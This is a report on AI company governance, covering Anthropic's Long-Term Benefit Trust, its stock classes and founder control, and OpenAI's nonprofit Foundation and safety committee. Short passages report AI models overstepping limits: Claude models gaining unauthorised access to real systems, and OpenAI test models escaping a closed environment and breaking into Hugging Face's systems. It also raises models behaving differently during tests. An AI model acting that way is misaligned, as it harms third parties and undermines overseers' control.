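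Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a model in four days, and they think it is too dangerous. They can ask the four directors they elected to call a meeting and vote against the release. If all four agree, the release is blocked by four votes to three, but if one sides with the chief executive, it goes ahead by the same margin.

The trustees could then remove the dissenter, but they would have to find a replacement who was willing to serve, free of conflicts and likely to agree with them. The new director would need time to read the evidence, because the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before voting. Trustees who already had a candidate could move quickly, but the vacancy after Kreps's resignation suggests that they did not have one in 2026. Their power is better suited to changing the company's direction over several months than to stopping a release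 within a week.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", with a majority of directors accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders. In a later announcement about a new trustee, Anthropic described the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and management, who don't have to follow its advice.

A good argument for keeping the trustees at this distance is that trustees who gave orders would be running the company without a director's right to see its records. The distance also limits the damage a bad trustee could do. According to KSL, even if the Class T stock passed to someone uncommitted to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

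But having no direct say in company decisions restricts good trustees too. The law leaves directors largely free to be cautious or bold about a risky model, so the trustees can choose the kind of person who decides, but not the decision. The threat of removal gives them some influence afterwards, though not much over a director who is already rich and has plenty of other work. They therefore have to judge candidates well at the outset, and because they fill only four of the seven seats, one bad choice could lose them their majority.

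## Who the trustees are, what they are told and what they have done

Nine people have served on the Trust since Anthropic named the first five trustees in September 2023, and only one of those five remains. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces the company's explanation of the first two departures.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
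| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | September 2023 | Serving | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body |
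| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of the charity Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US, later chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Serving | |
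| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | Serving | |

Press reports from September 2026 named only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. Stubbs joined on 21 October, and Kahn reported that one of the five places was still empty. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a fifth trustee since.

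The Trust has not had its full five members since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three for about fourteen months after Christiano left, again from January to July 2026, and again for eleven weeks after Cuéllar left. The only trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson when Kreps and Hastings joined Anthropic's board, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when Liddell and Narasimhan joined. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two votes were enough to elect each director they have chosen.

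### The shortage of AI safety specialists

According to Anthropic's stock market filing, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three well. Christiano was the only trustee with a career in technical AI safety research, and he left after about seven months. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, which would make the shortage of AI safety expertise matter more.

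The trustees may see their job more broadly. Anthropic presented Fontaine's appointment as a response to the growing importance of AI for national security. Shah said Cuéllar would help with geopolitical competition, and the company said Bernanke would bring expertise on how AI is changing the economy. A technical researcher would know less about these subjects. The trustees also don't need training in machine learning to judge whether a board candidate will stand up to a chief executive. Stubbs was on the team that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". She was unlikely to criticise a new trustee, but the discovery did surprise physicists.

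The trustees also advise on risk, and this defence works less well for that than for choosing directors. Suppose Anthropic's staff report that a new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. A judge or an economist might accept that conclusion without knowing to ask, as a specialist would, whether the model behaves differently during tests and how hard the testers tried to draw out the dangerous knowledge.

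Specialists are also hard to keep. The field is small, and people who know it well often have other work that conflicts with a seat on the Trust. Matheny left to avoid such a conflict, and Christiano left for a government job. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker. The trustees could partly make up for the lack of specialists by asking an independent one to read technical reports for them, if Anthropic allowed an outsider to see the reports.

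### Selection, pay and outside ties

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, and the founders took part. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that their involvement might help preserve the company's mission but might also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. But someone had to choose the first trustees, and investors would have been a worse choice because the trust is meant to restrain them. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so three of the four current trustees were chosen by other trustees rather than the board.

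The company still has some say in who becomes a trustee. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Six months later, Quartz (2026) reported that all trustees are selected independently of management and investors. Both statements can be true if managers comment on candidates but do not vote. But trustees who work with the company's leaders may be reluctant to appoint someone those leaders strongly oppose.

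One-year terms make it easy to replace a weak trustee, because the others can decline to re-elect that person, but they also make departures hard for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms" but gave no reason. They may have wanted to leave, or their colleagues may have wanted them gone. Both praised Anthropic's leaders, but people leaving a board usually do, so their praise is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

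Quartz also reported that trustees are paid only for their time and service and hold no stake in the company. The ban on stock is a substantial safeguard because a fee for time served does not rise with the share price. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.001% of the company was worth $15 million, so even a tiny grant of shares could have affected a trustee's view of a costly delay.

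But people can depend on a company without owning any of it. Cuéllar left the Trust on 4 August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. As a trustee for the previous six and a half months, he had a vote on who would sit on the board that oversees her.

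There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. When he joined the Trust, he was planning to return to Stanford University. The larger concern is that his move gives any trustee who would like a senior post at Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Governments often make officials wait before they join a company they have overseen. If the Trust has a similar rule, it did not stop Cuéllar from moving directly from the Trust to Anthropic.

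Other trustees have looser ties to Anthropic. Stubbs advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped its members get access to Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role less than three weeks before he joined the Trust, though he stayed on the faculty's AI committee. Anthropic says Bernanke will contribute to its economic research as well as overseeing the company. Both ties are weaker than owning stock, but a trustee who does research with Anthropic's staff may find it harder to confront their bosses.

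Charitable donations could create a larger conflict. Kahn reported that in October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations. Shah, the Trust's chair, runs a large charity. There is no indication that the fund will support it, and Anthropic may have other rules for such cases. But a ban on trustees owning stock would not prevent a grant to a trustee's employer.

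### What the trustees learn, and from whom

The trustees' firmest right to information comes from the charter, which entitles them to advance notice of major steps. Such steps are rare. Anthropic releases new models several times a year, but an ordinary release to customers does not clearly count as a major step.

In practice the trustees seem to learn a good deal more. An Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that before the company releases a model, the trustees receive a Capability Report, which assesses the model's dangerous capabilities, and a Safeguards Report, which assesses whether the protections are adequate. The employee added that Anthropic consults the trustees about changes to its safety framework, although the board makes the final decision. In its own announcements, the company says only that the trustees advise on critical decisions, particularly those involving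 AI's risks and effects on society.

If this account is right, the trustees are much better informed than ordinary stockholders, and they learn things early enough to object. But this reporting is a practice, which is easier to abandon than a right in the charter. Trustees could go to court if they did not receive a notice the charter requires, but if managers sent a Capability Report the night before a launch, the trustees might only be able to complain or threaten to replace directors. Relations between the trustees and management have apparently been good so far, so nobody outside knows whether the reports would continue during a serious quarrel.

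Anthropic's own staff also write these reports, which cover events the company has planned. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The practices the employee described would not necessarily bring accidents like these to the trustees' attention, because they are neither releases nor changes to the safety framework. The trustees could ask a director they elected to investigate, since directors can inspect company records, but they would first need to know that an incident had happened.

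### The record so far

The trustees have used their power most clearly to elect directors, though the directors they elected became a majority late, and Kreps's seat on the board then stayed empty for months. From August to October 2026, three trustees were trying to fill that seat and two places on the Trust, and they filled one of the Trust places first. A careful search might explain some of the delay, especially for new trustees, who must accept owning no stock in one of the world's most valuable companies.

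The four directors credited to the trustees (Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) all built their careers in large companies, and none is an AI safety researcher. Narasimhan has relevant experience because a drug company has to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. He and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, as KSL reported, so the trustees' choices already affect how the board handles safety.

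People who have spent decades making companies grow may be reluctant to slow one down, but rich and well-known directors have less to lose by annoying a chief executive. The directors chosen by the trustees have not yet opposed Anthropic's management in any publicly known board vote, so there is little evidence for either prediction. The trustees have not publicly removed a director either.

In April 2026, according to a summary of a Financial Times article, the trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company gave it only to selected organisations. This is the most interesting item in the trustees' record because it concerns the kind of decision for which Anthropic created the Trust. But the trustees were giving advice, which shows much influence only if managers had been inclined to release the model more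 widely.

The trustees' most useful work may be private advice, which outsiders would seldom hear about, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the trustees are useful or passive. Most public information about the Trust comes from Anthropic's announcements, which quote trustees alongside the company's president. When The Harvard Crimson asked Stubbs about his appointment, he referred all questions to Anthropic. That is odd for someone whose job is to oversee the company independently, though he may have done it for convenience.

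### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic described the Trust's main features in 2023 but did not publish the trust agreement, which contains the detailed rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust on terms that nobody outside the company could check. More broadly, it argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

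The agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, when loops noted that the Trust did not have to make any public filings about it. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz still called the Trust opaque. Outsiders could not tell how large a majority of stockholders was needed to override the trustees, whether the voting agreement limited the trustees' choice of directors, or whether their duty to balance profit and mission obliged them to make sure Anthropic earned a profit.

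In Anthropic's defence, private companies and private trusts ordinarily keep such agreements confidential. Anthropic volunteered in 2023 that stockholders had a failsafe, and said it was not yet ready to offer the Trust as an example to others. It later began listing the current trustees and directors on a main page of its website, which the critical post's author welcomed.

None of this fully answers the objection. Anthropic uses the Trust to reassure the public that it will not put profit first, but the public can't judge that reassurance without knowing how easily investors could undo the arrangement. loops argued that people have a legitimate interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI models, and that Anthropic should therefore publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement. Commercial confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold them, because few ordinary companies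 ask for public trust based on a private contract.

The filing of 26 October 2026 confirmed what the trustees can and cannot vote on. It also has separate sections on the governance structure and its risks. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, which makes it more reliable than a company blog post. The filing could do nothing about the shortage of AI safety specialists or the trustees' ties to the company. Its wording on independence is slightly more cautious than before. In 2023 Anthropic said that the Trust "is an independent body", while in the filing it is "intended to operate as" one. The change may simply reflect routine legal drafting.

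Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier told him that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on such questions. So even if the trustees elected a majority of careful, independent directors, managers could still release a model without asking the board.

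## The votes of founders, employees and investors, and how the Trust can be ended

The trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors but have no vote on general stockholder matters. The company's seven co-founders can outvote everyone else on those matters, and with enough employee support they can apparently overrule the trustees as well. Anthropic adopted this arrangement when it listed its shares in November 2026. Before that, outside investors had a large part in any decision to end the Trust.

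### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public. The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on Lichtenberg.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own about 240 million shares each | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% on general matters | Full |
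| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | None |
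| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class N shares let Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic's growth without voting on how it is run. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. Amazon has also accepted a 12% cap on its stake, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

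Class E stock gives employees a vote but no money, and Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses it. The "limited matters" on which its holders vote seem to include changes to the Trust, because Mowshowitz says employees have a part in overruling the trustees, and Class E is the only stock that Anthropic reserves for them.

### The founders' share and what ends it

The co-founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. In September 2026, they were asking existing stockholders to approve their special voting rights, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

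Without those rights, other stockholders could easily have outvoted the founders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, so there must be around 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders hold about a tenth. The Class F share gives them a majority of the general votes, and Anthropic cannot dilute that majority by issuing more stock.

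The founders' votes no longer depend on their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares that two charities own, under two irrevocable proxies (permanent authorisations) that Rijo found among the filed contracts.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so while all seven remain, four of them can direct 50.1% of the vote. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes.

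The Class F share ends once the number of founders in Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days. Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave, and the share has no fixed end date. The seven are only the "initial" members of Founder LLC, so other people may be able to join later. But the test counts only founders, so admitting new executives would not keep the share in place.

This rule could eventually leave very few people in charge. If three founders remain and a simple majority of them decides, two people direct 50.1% of the vote. Those two could be siblings, Dario and Daniela Amodei.

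When the Class F share ends, Anthropic's board will become staggered. According to KSL, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. This will make the board harder to replace just as the founders' majority disappears. Companies once used staggered boards widely to deter hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned them this century in favour of annual elections, which make directors more responsive to stockholders.

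### What controlled-company status excuses

The Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so Anthropic is a controlled company, and Nasdaq exempts it from the independence rules for its board, pay committee and nominating committee. The exemption does not affect anyone's votes or release the directors from their legal duties.

Nasdaq designed the exemption for companies with a dominant owner, reasoning that such an owner can protect its own interests. That reasoning doesn't fit Anthropic well, because the Trust has no economic stake and needs a board independent of management more than an ordinary owner does.

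Ending the Trust would probably not end the exemption. If nobody held Class T stock, the founders' 50.1% would presumably apply to every board seat, making Founder LLC the controlling holder. Anthropic would have to follow the ordinary rules only after losing both the Trust and the Class F share.

### Who can amend or end the Trust

Someone who wanted to weaken the trustees could try to change either the charter, which gives Class T stock its votes, or the trust agreement.

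In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time as the company's technology became more powerful.

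Anthropic did not publish the percentages, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and quoted them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's charter rights either by winning separate votes among the founders, the Series A investors and the other investors with voting preferred stock, or by winning a very large share of all the votes together. The rules became stricter one year after the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board.

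| Period | Separate votes, all three required | Or one combined vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until one year after the trustees' final increase in power | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of Series A, and of other voting preferred stock | 75% |
| After that | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of Series A, and 75% of other voting preferred stock | 85% |

Stein-Perlman dated the trustees' final increase in power to November 2024, so the 85% rule would have applied from November 2025. If he is right, the trustees could have elected a majority of the board about 17 months before they did, a longer delay than one would infer from Anthropic's fundraising totals alone.

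Changing these parts of the charter also required the support of 75% of the directors, which meant four votes on a board of five and would mean six on a board of seven. Two directors could block a change in either case, so the trustees had strong protection against charter amendments well before their directors were a majority. Stein-Perlman was less sure about the trust agreement, which was still secret and might have contained an easier route.

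By September 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no provision in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trustees and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust without the trustees' consent must be in the trust agreement.

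That agreement is now public. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the filing of 26 October 2026, alongside five charter and bylaw documents. The company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts with suppliers and investors, including prices and revenue targets.

Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. His summary gives no percentage for either group. The 85% figure that circulated before the listing comes from the older charter, which counted the votes of a class of preferred investors and gave employees no separate role, so it is not a reliable guide to the present rule. The exhibits are a more reliable source for the exact threshold than press reports.

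Under the old system of separate votes, the founders and two groups of investors all had to agree. If Mowshowitz is right, the main change is that employees seem to have taken the investors' place.

### Four disputes, counted vote by vote

**Directors elected by the Trust want to dismiss the chief executive.** Suppose all four of them vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the other three directors, including him and his sister, vote against. On a full board, the motion passes four to three. He would lose his job but keep his seat on the board, because the Trust did not elect him and cannot remove him without cause. Likewise, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the four directors without cause, because the founders did not elect them.

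If one of the Trust's four seats is vacant, as one was for months in 2026, the vote ties three to three and the motion fails. The chief executive then stays in office without needing a tie-breaking vote.

The vacancy also makes it harder to hold the meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, a quorum is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones, so a seven-seat board needs four directors present. With only three Trust-elected directors, the other three could prevent a vote by staying away. The trustees can avoid both problems by filling the seat before they start a dispute.

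**Public stockholders oppose the founders on a general vote.** Suppose investors propose that Anthropic publish more about its safety testing, and the founders object. Out of every 1,000 votes, Founder LLC has 501 and all the Class A shares together have 499. The founders would win 501 to 499 even if every Class A share, including their own, were voted against them. In a real election, turnout would be lower and the margin wider. If holders of a fifth of the Class A shares do not vote, the investors can get at most 399 votes.

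The investors can win only if the founders disagree. If no option has the support of four founders, and 70% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, Founder LLC must divide its own votes 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. Such a split lets the public investors decide, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private.

**Founders and employees want to end the Trust.** This might well happen after the first dispute, if the founders wanted to reverse the chief executive's dismissal. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would need the approval of Founder LLC, which four founders can give, and enough employee votes. As an invented example, suppose the two groups vote separately, employees have 6,000 votes, and a simple majority of those is enough. Four founders and 3,001 employee votes could then end the Trust over the trustees' objections. If 3,000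 employee votes were cast against ending it, the Trust would survive, and public investors could not affect the result in either case.

This would have been much harder under the old threshold of 85% of all general votes. Class F would have given the founders 50.1% of those votes, so they would have needed another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9 belonging to Class A. That is about 70% of all Class A votes, which they could hardly have reached without outside investors.

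Employees are also more likely than investors to take the founders' side in a crisis. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune. Anthropic's employees could support the founders by voting instead of threatening to leave.

Managers also have some influence over who can cast that vote, since they decide whom to hire. A safety researcher who resigns in protest and joins a rival AI company loses the Class E stock, so some of the people most likely to defend the trustees would no longer have a vote. But employees know far more than investors about how the company behaves. Founders who wanted to drop the Trust for commercial reasons could not do it alone, and many employees could refuse to help them.

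Suppose five of the seven founders leave Founder LLC. After 90 days the Class F share ends, and the Class A holders' part of the general vote rises from 49.9% to 100%. They can then elect three directors, while the trustees still elect four. If the staggered board puts one of those three seats in each group, investors can replace one director at the first annual meeting, two by the second and all three by the third, but they would still lose a board vote by four to three.

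Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point, and the arithmetic supports him as long as the trustees keep all four seats filled. But the staggered terms could also weaken the trustees. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless the charter preserves the trustees' power to remove their directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who disappointed them. If nobody takes over the founders' part in amending the Trust, the trustees would become very hard to overrule, but if the public takes it over, a large enough group of investors could end the Trust.

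### Is the Trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman suggested that the Trust might have no real power. At the time, stockholders could apparently abolish it on terms that Anthropic kept secret. He did not claim to have proved that the Trust was powerless, but he thought it was up to Anthropic to show otherwise.

He softened this position after reading the charter. He called the lack of anything bad in it a small positive sign. After trying to work out who owned which shares, he tentatively judged the thresholds very reasonable. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

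Anthropic has since met the demand for publication, more than two years later and as part of a stock market filing that required extensive disclosure. The worry about investors has also weakened. Under the older rules, a hostile investor might have hoped to buy or recruit enough votes to abolish the Trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell the shares at a higher price. Today all the Class A stock together carries less than half of the general votes, and Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. While the founders remain, investors need their help to remove the trustees.

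The argument is much stronger if "stockholders" means the founders and employees. Suppose the directors chosen by the trustees block a release that most of the founders and employees believe is safe. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees can overrule the trustees. Anthropic has shown that the Trust can withstand its investors, but not that it can withstand the company's own founders and employees. Executives who are sure of their own judgment are at least as likely as investors to want a dangerous release.

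The Trust still has some power. Four votes out of seven are enough to dismiss a chief executive, and the founders would then have to persuade a large number of employees, probably in public, to abolish a body that Anthropic has praised for years. That would take time and do some damage to the company's reputation. Some power to end the Trust is also defensible, because trustees whom nobody can remove could do a great deal of harm. But Anthropic appears to have given that power to the people the trustees are supposed to supervise.

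### The founders' votes as protection and as danger

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by citing the founders' character and commitment. They are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Public investors often want quick returns, and a company that delays a profitable model for safety reasons might face a campaign to replace its leaders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from such demands.

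The Trust alone would give only part of this protection. Without the Class F share, a determined group of investors could win every general vote, choose the other three directors and continually pressure the rest of the board. They might also be able to change the Trust, depending on the threshold Anthropic had set.

Founder control is common in technology, and it has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, so the control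 may not have caused the better returns. The figures also don't measure whether founders take fewer risks with other people's safety.

The argument against the share is that it gives the same few people a great deal of power at every level. Popular AI points out that a small group's judgments on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. Dario Amodei runs the company, sits on its board, belongs to Founder LLC and votes two charities' shares. His sister is president, chairs the board and helps choose its candidates. A public investor who thinks the siblings have made a serious mistake can sell, but cannot vote either of them out.

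The founders also have a financial interest in the company. At the offer price of $83, a holding of 240 million shares was worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% of it would still have about $4 billion. That is no reason to doubt the pledges, which are unusually generous. But a founder with that much stock would, like an investor, gain from a higher share price, unlike the trustees, who are not allowed to own stock.

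The Class F share also does not reduce financial pressure from contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies the company with chips, has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". A founder with 50.1% of the votes can ignore a stockholder who complains about a delayed model, but may have to find other funding if the delay causes Anthropic to miss a revenue target.

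## Nonprofit control at OpenAI and the agreements with two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, is responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have legal authority to hold the Foundation to its purpose. The Foundation is older than the business it controls and used to manage that business outright. Now it appoints the directors, holds several vetoes and can intervene on safety.

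### From a charity to a $500 billion company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware non-stock corporation, so it had no stockholders to elect directors or collect profits, and its board chose its own members. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, its founding documents dedicate it to making AGI benefit all of humanity, rather than to "the private gain of any person". Donors, including co-founder Elon Musk, paid for the early work. Musk gave $38 million.

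In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money. The nonprofit owned a management company that ran the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's directors had the final say over the whole business. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit. If the cap were 100 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

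The arrangement seemed to make investors nervous, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*, a history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment in 2025 conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept only a minority stockholder's votes.

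OpenAI reversed that part of the plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. By then Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had been reviewing the restructuring for seven months. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The department has an interest in taking the credit, but both officials could have gone to court, and OpenAI described long discussions with their offices.

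On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which replaced the old claims on its profits with ordinary stock. Its for-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

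| Step | Who chose the directors | Who could claim the profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 nonprofit | The nonprofit's own board | Nobody |
| 2019 capped-profit subsidiary | The nonprofit's board, which also managed the subsidiary | Investors up to a cap, the nonprofit above it |
| December 2024 plan, abandoned in May 2025 | Stockholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | Stockholders; OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that the caps would go |
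| October 2025 recapitalization | The Foundation appoints every company director | All stockholders in proportion to their shares, with no cap |

It is hard to judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price for the profits it gave up. According to 2023 news reports, its direct stake was only about 2%, so 26% looks like a large gain. But it lost its claim to all profits above the caps, which would have been worth most if AGI made OpenAI extremely profitable. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the exchange, and California's agreement relies on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

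### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which only it holds. (Anthropic also uses the letter N, but for shares with almost no votes.) Under the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them.

The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with the other stockholders. Not For Private Gain cites a clause in the company's charter that lets two-thirds of the stockholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match the October 2025 stakes, the other stockholders hold 74% of the votes, and they would need about nine-tenths of those to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors could not install a director of their own.

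OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- merge, or sell a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These vetoes protect the mission and the Foundation's own position. They don't cover budgets, ordinary product launches or the choice of chief executive. If the Foundation dislikes one of those decisions, its main remedy is to replace the directors who allowed it. All these rights last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give the stock up.

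### The power to halt a release

OpenAI's managers first assess a model against the company's own risk thresholds. Even if the model passes, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may require more safeguards or halt the release. For example, if tests place a model just below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, managers could treat it as cleared. The committee could still hold it back because it doubts the tests, without having to show that anyone had broken a rule.

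The agreement with California also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly which actions need approval.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes May 2026 court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. This is stronger evidence than anything publicly known about Anthropic's trustees, because Kolter described specific interventions in court. But the coalition found no details of when or why the committee acted, and the testimony does not show what would happen if Sam Altman, the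 chief executive, wanted to go ahead despite a request for delay.

The committee also needs to hear about problems that arise long before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could probably have intervened. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

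### What the attorneys general obtained

Both states had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. In October 2025, each agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for largely the same commitments from OpenAI.

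The best-known commitments are the Foundation's control of the board, the committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security. Several others determine whether those can work in practice:

- **Resources.** OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, services and access to research that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
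- **Independent directors.** Most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. The company's own board judges who qualifies.
- **Meetings.** Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter.
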